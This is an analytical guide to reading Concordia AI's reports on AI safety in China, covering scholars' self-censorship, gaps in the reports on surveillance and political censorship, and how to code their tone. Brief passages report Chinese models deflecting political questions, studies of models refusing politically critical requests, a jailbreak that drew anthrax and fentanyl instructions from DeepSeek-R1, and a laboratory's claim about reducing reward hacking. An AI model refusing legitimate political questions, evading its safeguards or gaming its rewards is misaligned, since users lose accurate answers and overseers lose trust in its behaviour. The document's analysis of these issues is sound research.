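A newer survey supports this. In March 2025 Ito, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response*, surveyed 574 China scholars in Japan and received 362 valid responses (63.1 per cent). Of the respondents, 27.1 per cent had met obstacles to their research and 21.8 per cent had encountered censorship. When advising graduate students on what to study, 43.2 per cent took political sensitivity into account, so caution may affect research before students choose a topic. Scholars of literature, thought and philosophy had less trouble than social scientists. These figures can't be compared with those from 2018 to show a trend, because the Japanese sample included far more people in the humanities and the survey took place after China had detained several scholars from Japanese universities.

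Foreign scholars have also become less able to check what people in China write. Rory Truex's *Researching China in Hard Times* (2024) looks back on the survey he ran with Greitens. According to a summary by Ito and colleagues, Truex argues that long periods of fieldwork in China have become nearly impossible since 2018, and especially since 2020. This makes authors in Beijing more valuable as sources, but it also leaves fewer people who could correct them.

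Research on scholars who work inside China is closer to Concordia AI's situation. Ito and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and Plantan for evidence that party oversight, cautious publishers and signals from peers have led such scholars to censor themselves. Ning Leng has also drawn on interviews and more than 5,000 hand-coded publications by scholars at American and Chinese universities from 1985 to 2022, according to a talk announcement on idw, a German science news service. Comparing the two groups can reveal differences in published work that the scholars might not notice or admit, but it can't show that fear caused every difference, because the groups also have different funders, data and careers. All these people are academics, and a policy group with consulting clients and seats on official committees has different things to lose.

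### Whether English is safer

People who follow China often assume that its authorities tolerate more in English. This is reasonable, since few Chinese citizens will read a long English report, so it is less likely to spread at home or mobilize people. Link similarly thought that scholarly journals had more freedom because so few people read them.

Sixth Tone seemed to support the assumption for several years. The English-language news outlet in Shanghai, owned by a state media group, covered social problems in China for foreign readers with unusual freedom, but its limits later tightened. The change shows that freedom in English can depend on permission that the authorities can withdraw. The case is weaker evidence about Concordia AI, because a state owner can instruct its editors, while officials would have to pressure a private organization from outside.

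Gao Shanwen was the chief economist of SDIC Securities, a state-owned brokerage, and Fortune (2024) reports that he had advised regulators and top officials. At a forum in Washington on 12 December 2024, Gao said that nobody knew China's real growth rate. He thought it might have averaged about 2 per cent over the previous two or three years, although the official figure was close to 5 per cent.

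Xi was furious, ordered an investigation and then told the authorities to discipline Gao, according to unnamed sources in Wei's (2025) Wall Street Journal report, *Xi Muzzles Economist In Drive To Silence Criticism*. Perepechko's summary of that report, *China has launched an investigation against an economist*, adds that Xi banned Gao from speaking publicly.

Gao's difficulties seem to have started before he spoke in English to Americans at the Washington forum. On 3 December he had given a speech in Shenzhen that several platforms streamed live. China Digital Times reports that he discussed youth unemployment and suggested that China had significantly overstated its growth. By the day of the forum, Probe International's *China's Economy* (2024) was already reporting that his WeChat account had been shut down. The same had happened to Fu Peng, another brokerage economist, who had spoken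 about the economy at a closed event in Shanghai.

Gao therefore seems to have lost his account for what he said in China, and he came under investigation only after he spoke in Washington. Speaking in English abroad clearly did not protect him. It is less certain whether it made his punishment worse, because he had also repeated the offence and given a figure. He also worked for a state-owned company, so officials could discipline him more easily than staff of a private group.

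The subject of Gao's remarks may have mattered more than the language. He contradicted one of the government's most important statistics. When Concordia AI gives a Chinese company's model a low score, it embarrasses the company but doesn't contradict an official score, because the government hasn't published one. Concordia AI would be in a situation closer to Gao's if it wrote that the CAC was approving dangerous models and misleading the public about them.

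Chinese regulators do take notice of work in English. Since 2017, they have pressed Western publishers to restrict access to politically sensitive material or risk losing the Chinese market. Cooper interviewed 12 academics and 12 people in publishing about this pressure for *Conditions of Academic Journal Censorship Complicity and Resistance in China*. An English report probably still attracts less attention in China than the same text in Chinese. Writing in English helps most with subjects that officials want to keep from the Chinese public, and least with criticism that embarrasses the leadership abroad.

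### What open publication proves

Some observers think the limits hardly affect Concordia AI. The host of The Cognitive Revolution argued in 2026 that the organization's risk monitoring site is evidence against the idea that China doesn't care about AI safety. The site compares the abilities and safeguards of 47 models from China and elsewhere, and anyone can read it in Chinese or English. The show's notes say that Concordia AI publishes it "without apparent difficulty".

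For model testing, this is a good argument. Concordia AI's results are unflattering to Chinese companies, and it publishes them in Chinese, so officials and clients can easily read them. It also doesn't seem to have softened them much. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American research group, found a similar ranking when he tested how easily people could break models' safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest to break, followed by Google's and xAI's, and then the Chinese ones. If fear had led Concordia AI to flatter Chinese developers, its ranking should have differed from Gleave's.

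The argument is much weaker as evidence about other subjects, because readers see only the work that reached publication. If Concordia AI ran 12 studies in a year and published all of them, its website would look the same as if it had run 15 and dropped three that would have embarrassed a ministry. One of Greitens and Truex's respondents, discussing research on China in general, saw plenty of very critical articles but could not know "how many pieces were never submitted for review". An author may also drop an idea before doing any work on it, leaving not even an unpublished draft.

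The possibility that studies are missing doesn't prove that any are. Treating critical reports as a façade and missing ones as proof of censorship makes the claim of censorship impossible to test. The published scores show that a Beijing organization can criticise the safeguards of named Chinese models. The foreign ministry official can tell her minister that, but she can't infer that the same organization would publish an equally harsh assessment of a regulator, a police system or the army.

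Readers also cannot tell from the reports whether an official has ever interfered with them. If a ministry official phoned before publication and asked for a paragraph to be removed, the finished report would look the same as if an editor had cut it for length. Stronger evidence would be an account from someone who worked on the report, a written instruction, or a published passage that disappeared without explanation. The phrase "without apparent difficulty" in the show's notes describes only what an outsider could see, which would not include such a call.

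### Why AI safety is tolerated

China's leaders have made AI safety easier to write about by discussing it themselves. In his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for faster improvement in "safeguards against loss of control" and for legal, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. An author who writes that Chinese developers have done too little about loss of control can present her criticism as helping to carry out Xi's wishes. Officials would find it awkward to punish her for repeating a concern he has voiced publicly.

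Asking for stricter safeguards also doesn't challenge how the state already behaves. The Cognitive Revolution's host said that Chinese companies had to wait about six months in 2023 to release their chatbots while officials wrote standards. Concordia AI mainly criticizes companies, and it proposes remedies that officials could adopt and take credit for.

But a leader's endorsement can also prevent criticism. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, who lived in Beijing during the pandemic, told Wichmann and Nielsen (2026), in an interview for *China's AI Strategy and the Global Information Space*, that once Xi had approved the zero-Covid policy, no one could really point out its problems. Xi has so far endorsed a goal for AI, and an author can safely say that companies are falling short of it. If he endorsed a particular testing system, a report that the system did not work would imply that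 he had made a mistake.

A serious accident could have a similar effect. A warning about loss of control that counted as advice before the accident may afterwards be taken as an accusation against the officials who approved the model. An author who questioned those officials' account would be contradicting the state on a matter of fact, as Gao did. Tolerance might also shrink if leaders came to see safety as a foreign argument for slowing China down, or if workers began to protest about losing their jobs to AI.

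Link's essay describes how quickly official approval can end. In the 1980s the party promoted *qigong*, a form of breathing exercise, as a source of national pride, and the central government set up a national *qigong* association. In the 1990s some *qigong* masters built organizations outside the party's control, most famously Falun Gong. The party then called Falun Gong an "evil cult" and suppressed much the same exercises it had encouraged. AI safety researchers are far from that position, since most of them work in universities and Concordia AI works through official committees. They would move closer to it if they started building a public movement of their own, even if it asked for the same safeguards Xi has called for.

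## How to find what a report leaves out

Outsiders can't see the studies that an organization dropped, but they can find the subjects missing from the reports it published. There are four steps:

1. Read the report's statement of scope and write down every subject it rules out.
2. List the subjects an informed outsider would expect, preferably before reading the rest.
3. Search the text for each one, noting what the report covers as well as what it lacks.
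4. Ask of each gap whether a legal ban, caution or an ordinary research reason explains it best.

The foreign ministry official can do all this in English with a search box. Her 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* is good to practise on because it states its scope unusually clearly.

### What the scope statement rules out

Concordia AI sets out the scope of its report on two slides near the front. The report covers severe risks from frontier AI, a focus Concordia AI says it shares with the 2023 British summit. It leaves out lethal autonomous weapons and most of AI security, including the protection of model weights from hackers, data security, and the physical security of the buildings where companies develop AI. It includes some borderline subjects, such as the use of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

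It helps to check whether a report's stated reason for an exclusion explains it. Concordia AI says it excludes autonomous weapons in order to focus on non-military risks, which is close to circular. The British summit's focus doesn't fully explain the choice either. As Concordia AI describes it, that focus includes narrow AI systems in dangerous domains, and a drone that picks its own targets is arguably one of those. Concordia AI had to exclude weapons separately because the summit's definition would not clearly have done so.

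Excluding security also removes much of what Chinese officials mean by *anquan*. In November 2023, the Ministry of State Security posted an article on WeChat about data theft, cyberattacks, economic security, data poisoning and military security. Concordia AI summarised the post but counted only the cyberattacks and data poisoning as AI safety. That definition is reasonable, but a reader who wants to know what worries the ministry needs the full list.

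Each publication has to be checked separately for omissions. The 2023 edition ran to about 160 pages, and a forum post, *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, reproduces its executive summary. The summary lists six subjects: domestic governance, international governance, technical research, expert views, lab self-governance, and public opinion. When Concordia AI reviewed 2024 in its newsletter, it listed five areas as matching those in the earlier reports and left out public opinion. The poor quality of Chinese polls is enough to explain the omission. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* says that the newsletter, like the reports, focuses on extreme risks from frontier models.

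The 2024 edition's exclusions may not apply to the 2025 and 2026 editions, so a reader needs to check each edition separately. A subject missing from the 2026 report may be covered on its companion website.

### What an informed outsider would expect

The list of expected subjects should come from outside the report, because a report's own headings make its choice of subjects look natural. Organizations with other purposes are a good source. Several treat censorship and surveillance as AI safety matters, but Concordia AI's 2024 edition does not.

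China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, examined a group of standards that the CAC released in March 2025. Developers have to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly, and guard against 31 risks. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, though the list also includes some that safety teams outside China would recognize. A body that helped draft the standards also helped write a set of sample questions. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible terrorism and extremism. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments in December 2024 had contributed to the standards.

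China Media Project also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and said the government was working hard to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model named some and also praised the government's work. One question can't show how often models behave like this, but the answers fit the standards.

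The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) by the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) cites a July 2026 study that found political requirements increasingly built into China's standards for generative AI. HRIC also tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which avoided questions about Xi Jinping and the events of 4 June 1989 but assessed Donald Trump in detail. Models from elsewhere may have a milder form of the same problem. According to HRIC, Meta's Oversight Board tested ten leading models, including some from outside China, and found that they refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries, compared with 14 per cent for more permissive ones.

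The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, studies how the Chinese state uses AI. The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025) summarises a report that ASPI wrote with the Human Rights Foundation. According to the article, AI now does much of China's online censorship, and the government is funding language models in Uyghur and Tibetan to monitor what people say. The article also describes AI that helps draft indictments and systems that watch prisoners' facial expressions. It is a short summary that also makes a policy argument, so anyone relying on these claims should check the evidence in the full report.

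Other outside accounts add to the list. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese regulators as focused on controlling content rather than on catastrophic risk. *Red Lines* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, examines Chinese models as a threat to US national security and covers ideology and intelligence.

The work of these organizations provides a reasonable list of subjects to look for in a report: political control of what models say, surveillance and policing, Xinjiang (the region where most Uyghurs live), the military, and the state security agencies. But they have their own priorities, and a report can have different ones without being defective.

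### What a search of the text finds

The table shows how often some of these terms appear in the text of Concordia AI's 107 slides from 2024. The last two rows, on content security and loss of control, are there for comparison.

| Search term | Mentions | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 5 | The exclusion of weapons, the participants in foreign dialogues, and three times on a slide about security officials |
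| Ministry of State Security | 2 | The same slide on security officials, and the glossary |
| Surveillance | 0 | – |
| Censorship | 0 | – |
| Xinjiang | 0 | – |
| Content security | 8 | Mostly standards, industry tests and company practice |
| Loss of control | 7 | Official and expert statements, and a poll |

A count only helps the reader decide where to look. Concordia AI does discuss the state's security agencies in its slide about security officials. The slide reports that an engineer in a body under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, called loss of control a possible existential risk for humanity. It also quotes the minister of state security, who described generative AI as a frequent tool for "cognitive and public opinion warfare". But the slide doesn't describe how these agencies use AI themselves. Elsewhere, the report covers how the Chinese state regulates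 AI, pays for research and discusses the dangers, but it doesn't describe the state's use of AI to watch or censor its own citizens.

A search can also miss material that is in the report. "Propaganda" gets no results in the 2024 edition, although the report refers to the party's propaganda department by its official English name, the Publicity Department. Trying several words for each subject reduces this risk. "Police" and "human rights" also get no results, which is stronger evidence of a gap on surveillance than one missing word would be. A search may not find words inside images, and the databases that accompany the report have to be searched separately.

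Avoiding embarrassment to China doesn't fully explain what the report leaves out, because the report includes plenty that is unflattering. It finds that national leaders had no apparent focus on frontier safety and that China had issued no binding rules on frontier AI in the previous six months. It also notes that DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model didn't discuss testing against any safety benchmark, and that Shanghai AI Laboratory claimed to have reduced reward hacking, in which a model in training earns rewards without doing what its developers wanted, but didn't say how it measured success.

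The executive summary of the 2023 edition also doesn't mention the military, surveillance, censorship, Xinjiang or state security. This is much weaker evidence than a search of the full text, because a few pages can't include everything in a report of about 160. The summary does say that Chinese laboratories had taken a largely passive approach to governing frontier risks, so Concordia AI was already criticising companies in its first edition.

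Concordia AI's newsletter covers some subjects that the 2024 edition leaves out or barely mentions. *AI Safety in China #23* mentions lethal autonomous weapons and AI arms races. A later issue describes the Ministry of State Security's "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a guide to the risks of the AI agent OpenClaw. Concordia AI reported that the ministry warned the agent could spread misinformation, and that the manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote. But none of the headlines listed in the newsletter's archive from May to October 2026 refers to surveillance, censorship, Xinjiang or the military. Headlines show what the editors chose to lead with, but they are a poor guide to what is in the articles.

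### Whether Western reports have the same gaps

If the British summit's focus explains the gaps, Western authors who write about frontier risks in China should leave out much the same subjects. A fair comparison requires a report from about the same time, on similar risks, by authors outside the reach of Chinese law and politics. CNAS's report is a poor match because it is about national security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is also a poor match because Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng contributed to it.

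*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a Western paper from 2024, is much closer to Concordia AI's report and covers many of the same risks and documents. It uses open sources to identify government-linked Chinese institutions that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes (AISIs), and it recommends five as partners, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Its executive summary doesn't mention surveillance, Xinjiang or autonomous weapons. Authors who had no reason to fear Chinese law left these subjects out of a summary about AI safety in China, so the same omission in Concordia AI's report is weak evidence of legal pressure.

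Concordia AI and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* differ on the political content of the standard for generative AI that China issued in February 2024. Concordia AI says that most of the standard concerns "content security", and lists the origin and content of training data, watermarks, and the safety of what a model produces. It says that developers must check at least 4,000 samples of training data and that 96 per cent of those samples must comply, but it doesn't say what they must comply with. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* says that the tests cover bias, privacy violations and "political control over generated content". Readers of either report could have checked the standard itself, since an English translation had been available from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology since April.

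Two footnotes in the Western paper add that institutions linked to the party-state may differ from AISIs in democratic countries on what counts as misinformation or as public order and morality. This warning is mild, but Concordia AI's report has no equivalent.

The two sources also describe the computer scientist Gao Wen differently. Concordia AI calls him an academician, notes that he had given a presentation on AI to Xi, and reports his warning that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. The Western paper identifies him as the director of Peng Cheng Lab, whose close links to the Chinese military make it less suitable as a foreign partner. The descriptions may differ because the Western paper advises governments on whom to work with, while Concordia AI was summarising expert opinion. Still, a minister about to meet Gao would want to know about the lab's military links.

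Later Western work with a frontier focus also seems to give political control a sentence or two, without needing to widen its scope. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses a Chinese framework that covers loss of control and the misuse of open models. The paper first mentions the party's "unwavering focus" on the risks of information content, then turns to what is new in the framework. Singer and colleagues' paper on CnAISDA also explains the political purpose of China's AI evaluations.

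This comparison is limited because the 2024 Western paper cites material from Concordia AI, so it is not fully independent of Concordia. The paper was also written to help foreign institutes work with Chinese ones, which gave its writers a reason to be tactful. If everyone who wants to cooperate with China avoids the same subjects, comparing their reports won't reveal the omissions. The list of expected subjects should therefore also draw on work by groups such as ASPI, which does not aim to cooperate with China.

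### Which explanation fits each gap

Four questions help to separate legal bans, caution and ordinary research reasons:

- Could the author have written the missing passage from material that China has officially published? If so, a legal ban is unlikely.
- Has the same author covered the subject elsewhere? If so, a general fear of it is less likely.
- Do similar reports by authors outside China include it? If not, the reason may have nothing to do with China.
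- Does the gap fall inside a subject that the report covers? If so, its scope is a poor explanation.

Scope is the best explanation for why Concordia AI left out autonomous weapons. Concordia AI said it was excluding them and later mentioned them in its newsletter, and the Western paper's summary leaves them out too. Secrecy law and caution may also have played a part, but scope is enough to explain the omission.

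A report may also leave out AI security because it can't cover everything and because companies anywhere are reluctant to describe how they protect their models. There is little reason to look for another explanation.

**Surveillance and Xinjiang.** This gap is harder to explain because Concordia AI never says that it excludes these topics. Its focus on frontier risks explains the gap only if surveillance isn't a frontier risk, which is disputable. Concordia AI defines frontier AI partly by the type of model, and the language models that ASPI describes could be of that type. China Media Project points out that Benjamin Hilton, an AI safety strategist, says the catastrophic risks of AI include the power it could give authoritarian regimes to shape public opinion. Many reports on frontier AI use a narrower idea of misuse, centred on terrorists and criminals. Concordia AI may have adopted that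 idea because it was common, because it was politically safer, or for both reasons. Its report would look the same in each case. The Western paper has a similar gap, which makes the first reason more plausible but doesn't rule out caution.

**The politics of content security.** Caution is a more likely explanation for this gap than for the others. Concordia AI describes the standard in detail, so the subject was not out of scope. The standard was public, so summarising it broke no secrecy rule. Similar Western reports do mention the politics. The omission could still be innocent, because "content security" is a direct translation of the Chinese term and specialists know what it means. Concordia AI has also come closer to explaining the politics in its newsletter, where it notes that Chinese tests stress compliance with domestic laws and values. The official should therefore tell her minister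 that "content security" includes political censorship, citing China Media Project, but she shouldn't say that Concordia AI was afraid to explain it.

**Concordia AI's work with CAICT.** The Western paper cites a March 2024 call in which Concordia AI and CAICT jointly asked for examples of good practice in managing frontier risks. Concordia AI's report came out seven weeks later and describes CAICT on several slides without mentioning the call. Law and fear are unlikely reasons for the omission, because Concordia AI had announced the call on its own WeChat account. The call may have seemed too minor to include. Readers would still want to know that Concordia AI was working with an institute it described, and they would have to check another source to learn this.

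A report sometimes leaves out an event only because it hadn't happened yet. AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit has fulfilled them. The 2024 edition doesn't discuss those commitments because it came out a week before the summit. Timing wouldn't explain the same omission in a later edition.

### Results without names

A report can include a finding but leave out the details readers need most. In July 2025, CAICT tested whether 15 models from three companies would help users write harmful code. It rated two of the models high-risk but anonymized most of the results, according to ChinAI, an American newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Foreign readers can learn that some Chinese models had serious weaknesses, but for most results they can't tell which model was tested or whether its developer later fixed the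 problem.

Different summaries can make such a test look better or worse. Readers who learn only that two of 15 models reached the highest risk level may think the problem is small. Concordia AI told its readers that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, which makes the problem look large. Both summaries can be true, since a model may have inadequate safeguards without reaching the highest risk level. Without the full results, readers have to rely on CAICT's categories and can't decide for themselves where to draw the line.

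A legal ban probably isn't why the names are missing, since Concordia AI publishes scores for named Chinese models. CAICT may have left the names out as a precaution, because its parent ministry also promotes the industry. A commercial motive is at least as good an explanation. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that companies take part in CAICT's evaluations largely because a good score helps them sell products. If CAICT named the worst performers, fewer companies might volunteer the next year.

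A report that withholds names leaves out only part of its results, so readers can record exactly what is missing and look for another test that names the models. For the CAICT test, they know the number of models, the number of companies and the number rated high-risk, but not most of the individual results. The official can use CAICT's result to tell her minister that a Chinese state institute found serious weaknesses in Chinese models, but not to advise a government department on which Chinese model to avoid.

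Comparing successive versions of a document can reveal omissions that no single version shows. According to Ding, in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the published updates to CAICT's safety benchmark have narrowed in scope since April 2024. Standards can also narrow. An early draft of the generative AI standard mentioned long-term risks such as deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. In May 2024 the standards committee released the first draft of a more authoritative national version, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found no reference to long-term risks in it. The committee may have dropped them as too vague to test, or decided to cover them elsewhere. Its voluntary framework on AI risks, published that September, included loss of control and biological weapons, so the omission doesn't show that the subject had become forbidden.

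## How to read the tone of a report

Once the foreign ministry official knows what a report leaves out, she can look at how it describes the people and institutions it covers. A report can be accurate in every fact and still describe one kind of organization more harshly than another. To notice this, she has to separate what Concordia AI reports from its own opinions.

### Three kinds of sentence

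A description gives the contents of a document or the words of a speaker. An interpretation explains what they mean, why someone wrote or said them, or what may follow. A judgement evaluates the actor behind them, for instance by finding that a ministry did too little.

Concordia AI's account of Premier Li Qiang's speech at the 2025 World AI Conference combines description, interpretation and judgement. Concordia AI describes Li as calling for more global consensus on balancing development and safety. It interprets his attendance for the second year running as a signal of high-level backing. It also makes the mild judgement that the official summary gave "few updates" on China's positions on AI safety.

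A reader can check a description using only the document it describes. Checking an interpretation, which often comes with a verb such as "signals", "suggests" or "reflects", takes evidence from elsewhere. A judgement may depend on a single word, such as "only" in "the test covers only some of the risks".

The difference between description and interpretation is easy to lose when other people repeat a report. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Concordia AI's 2026 report finds that concern in Beijing has shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do. That is an interpretation of many documents. The column also states that Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. That is a description, which somebody could check by counting the papers again. A briefing that puts the two claims side by side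 makes them look equally firm.

Concordia AI's newsletter makes it easier than most publications do to tell reporting from opinion. Many of its items have the headings "Background", "Content" and "Implications", and most of its own views appear under "Implications". But the "Content" part can also include interpretation. For example, in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue that covers a new regulation on AI companions, that part refers to a "pro-industry framing throughout" the text.

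### How a description can carry an official view

The safest thing an author in Beijing can do is describe a published official text, because doing so reveals no secrets and accuses no one. These descriptions also help foreign readers, who often want to know exactly what a Chinese document contains.

But a faithful summary can also pass on the document's view of its subject. When Concordia AI summarised China's 2025 white paper on arms control, it wrote that the paper "reaffirms China's commitment to avoid an AI arms race". The word "reaffirms" implies that the commitment exists. Concordia AI could have written "The government says in the paper that it will avoid an AI arms race", which reports the same passage without endorsing the claim. If the official shortens Concordia AI's sentence for her minister, she may write that China is committed to avoiding an arms race, and so present a government's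 claim about itself as fact.

In one slide heading of the 2024 report, Concordia AI goes further and states in its own voice that China does not view the development of AI capabilities and safety as "zero-sum". Its evidence includes an essay by the science minister, Yin Hejun, who wrote that "development is the greatest security" and called for equal emphasis on development and governance. Officials may well believe this, but the heading doesn't show whether they choose development or safety when the two conflict. One clue, on the same slide, is that the government relaxed its draft rules on generative AI in 2023 after hearing from industry.

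Authors outside China do this too. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* criticises an opinion piece in Nature that treated China's dedication to regulating AI as a reason to follow its lead. China Media Project tested DeepSeek-R1 by jailbreaking it, and easily obtained instructions for producing anthrax and fentanyl. A list of regulations, however accurate, is poor evidence of how safe the regulated models are.

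### Counting praise and criticism

A reader who remembers one sharp phrase may think that a whole report was harsh, so it helps to count. A simple scheme has three steps:

1. Go through every sentence in a chosen sample and set aside those that only describe.
2. Note the target of each remaining sentence: the top leadership, ministries, local government, state-backed laboratories, private firms or foreign governments.
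3. Mark the sentence as praise if it credits the target with doing something well or doing more about safety, as criticism if it finds that the target did too little or did it badly, and otherwise as neutral.

Two further rules settle ambiguous cases in advance, so that they aren't later classified in whichever way is convenient. A sentence that both praises and criticises counts as criticism. A forecast, or a remark that something is unclear, counts as neutral.

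The sample is the executive summary of the 2024 report and the "Implications" paragraphs of two newsletters from the spring of 2026, *AI Safety in China #26* and the issue on AI companions. Together they contain 47 sentences, of which 14 only describe. Classifying the other 33 requires an extra row in the table for scholars and other experts, because Concordia AI writes about them often. The table groups official standards committees with the ministries, and CAICT and the government-backed industry associations with the state-backed laboratories.

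| Target | Praise | Neutral | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top leadership, or the national government as a whole | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ministries, regulators and standards committees | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Local government | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| State-backed laboratories, institutes and associations | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Private firms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign governments and the United Nations | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Scholars and other experts | 4 | 7 | 0 |
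| **Total** | **9** | **21** | **3** |

Most of the sentences are neutral, and praise outnumbers criticism by three to one. The praise is rarely warm. Typical examples are a statement that a standards committee is giving AI safety a higher priority and a description of a scholar's proposals as "notably concrete".

All three criticisms concern state-backed bodies below ministry level. In 2024 Concordia AI found that industry associations were concentrating on content and data security rather than frontier safety. In 2026 it made much the same point as Ding, that CAICT's published tests had narrowed. In 2025 those tests covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. Concordia AI added that the tests CAICT had announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of CAICT's new benchmark.

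Several codings are doubtful:

- The one sentence of praise for the leadership credits it with "balancing risk prevention" against its interest in large models. Another reader might call that neutral.
- Concordia AI observed that the final rules on AI companions had dropped requirements that industry would have struggled to meet. This counts as neutral here, but a company might take it as praise and a child-safety campaigner as criticism.
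- CAICT found that many AI agents running on personal devices struggled to refuse malicious tasks. Concordia AI was reporting somebody else's result, so the sentence counts as description. Otherwise it would be the only criticism of private firms.

The rule on uncertainty affects the count of criticisms most. Five of the neutral sentences describe an outcome as unclear or dependent on details still to come. According to one, for example, the effect of new rules on AI ethics reviews depends on "further implementation details". Specialists often express doubt this way. If all five counted as criticism, the total would rise from three to eight, with one criticism each of the national government and the ministries.

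The sample is also small, and nobody has repeated the coding. Both newsletters predate the 2026 annual report, and neither has an item on a particular company's safety record. The counts describe only these three texts and can't be generalized to everything Concordia AI publishes.

### Whom Concordia AI criticises, and how

The empty row for private firms shows how much a sample can miss. The 2024 report's best-known criticism, that three developers appeared to have taken "little action on frontier AI safety", is not in its executive summary. In the body of the report, Concordia AI wrote that DeepSeek's model lacked concrete safety measures, and that Zhipu AI had published no research on "superalignment", meaning ways to keep very advanced AI in line with human values, although its chief scientist had talked of working on it.

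American analysts have reached similar conclusions in similar language. The Indian Express's *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review of 857 models from nine Chinese companies by the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis found that none of the major developers had released a frontier text model with public test results covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The headline's 3.6 per cent sounds harsher than anything in Concordia AI's report, partly because SemiAnalysis counted every release since 2021, including many small or early models. The review gave no comparable figure for American companies.

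Concordia AI's executive summary is also softer on China's leaders than the slides it summarizes. The summary describes them as showing growing interest in large models "while balancing risk prevention". Fifty slides later, the report describes them as promoting development and safety "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". Both descriptions can be true, but a minister who read only the first would think the leaders were more concerned about severe risks than Concordia AI had found. The official should take her wording from the body of the report.

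Even in the body of a report, Concordia AI criticises leaders differently from companies. It notes what a speech or plan lacks but seldom says the leader should have included it. In its December 2025 newsletter, Concordia AI excused the arms control white paper's omission of AI's biological and nuclear risks. Official bodies had mentioned those risks elsewhere, so it suggested that the government may simply have wanted to highlight a workshop on chemical safety. In the same issue, it held an earlier statement against CAICT, calling the organization's silence on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons "surprising" because its president had spoken about them before.

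This could be deference to the central government, or it could be a sensible distinction, because CAICT had written 58 pages specifically about AI safety while the white paper covered all of arms control. One pair isn't enough to tell which, but ten or twenty would give a reader a fair idea of whether Concordia AI excuses some institutions more readily than others.

Some of the bluntest criticism of the state in the newsletter comes from Chinese scholars whose work Concordia AI summarises. In the same December issue, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues that China's system of AI rules suffers from weak implementation, poor coordination and unclear authority. In 2026 Concordia AI reported that two law scholars at Tongji University think China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models. The coding scheme misses both passages because they describe other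 people's work, but foreign readers still see the criticism, and Concordia AI chose to include it. Summarising scholars can let an author raise a problem without personally accusing a ministry, though it is also a normal purpose of this kind of newsletter.

Concordia AI gives its own assessment of company promises. In 2025 the AI Industry Alliance and CAICT published 43 common practices that companies were using to carry out their safety commitments. Concordia AI called these disclosures "relatively generic" and noted that the revised commitments did not define the frontier risks they mentioned.

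### Favourable readings

Concordia AI's praise is often a hopeful interpretation. For example, after reporting that nobody could verify Ant Group's claim about how many of its technical staff worked on ethics, Concordia AI added that the claim might indicate that Chinese companies have incentives to improve their safety practices. The claim might equally indicate that companies have incentives to say they are improving those practices.

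Two other examples concern private meetings. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning computer scientist who warns about losing control of AI, met Chinese officials in July 2025. Concordia AI thought it likely that he had raised such risks with them, but acknowledged that the official accounts didn't reveal which risks came up. Later that year, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their countries had good prospects for cooperation on AI. He didn't elaborate, and the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI. Concordia AI wrote that his remark "may indicate" Chinese interest in continuing talks. In both cases Concordia AI gives readers enough facts to disagree with its guess, so the official can use those facts without repeating the guess.

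Praise for Shanghai AI Laboratory needs to be read more carefully. Concordia AI said that several safety projects the laboratory presented at the 2025 conference "demonstrate" that the laboratory was acting on its director's proposals. One of these projects was the risk framework that the two organizations had written together, so Concordia AI was praising work that was partly its own, though it had disclosed this a few paragraphs earlier.

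### Research and advocacy by the same people

Tse's article, published in Time on 13 August 2025, argues a case to American readers, and its title includes the word "must". In *Op-Ed*, the extract that Concordia AI posted for its newsletter readers, Tse (2025) attacks the idea that the United States can ignore AI safety because China ignores it. He calls this "flawed logic" and says it provides an excuse for a "reckless race to the bottom".

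Tse's evidence is mostly description. In April 2025 Xi chaired a study session of the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, and warned of "unprecedented" risks from AI. China's national emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators require safety assessments before companies release generative AI, and when Tse wrote, they had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant products from the market. Tse concludes from facts like these that AI safety "has become a political priority in China", which is an interpretation. He doesn't explain here why the 3,500 products were non-compliant. Because *anquan* also covers political content, an American reader could easily take the removals as action against catastrophic risks, though many may have been unrelated to them.

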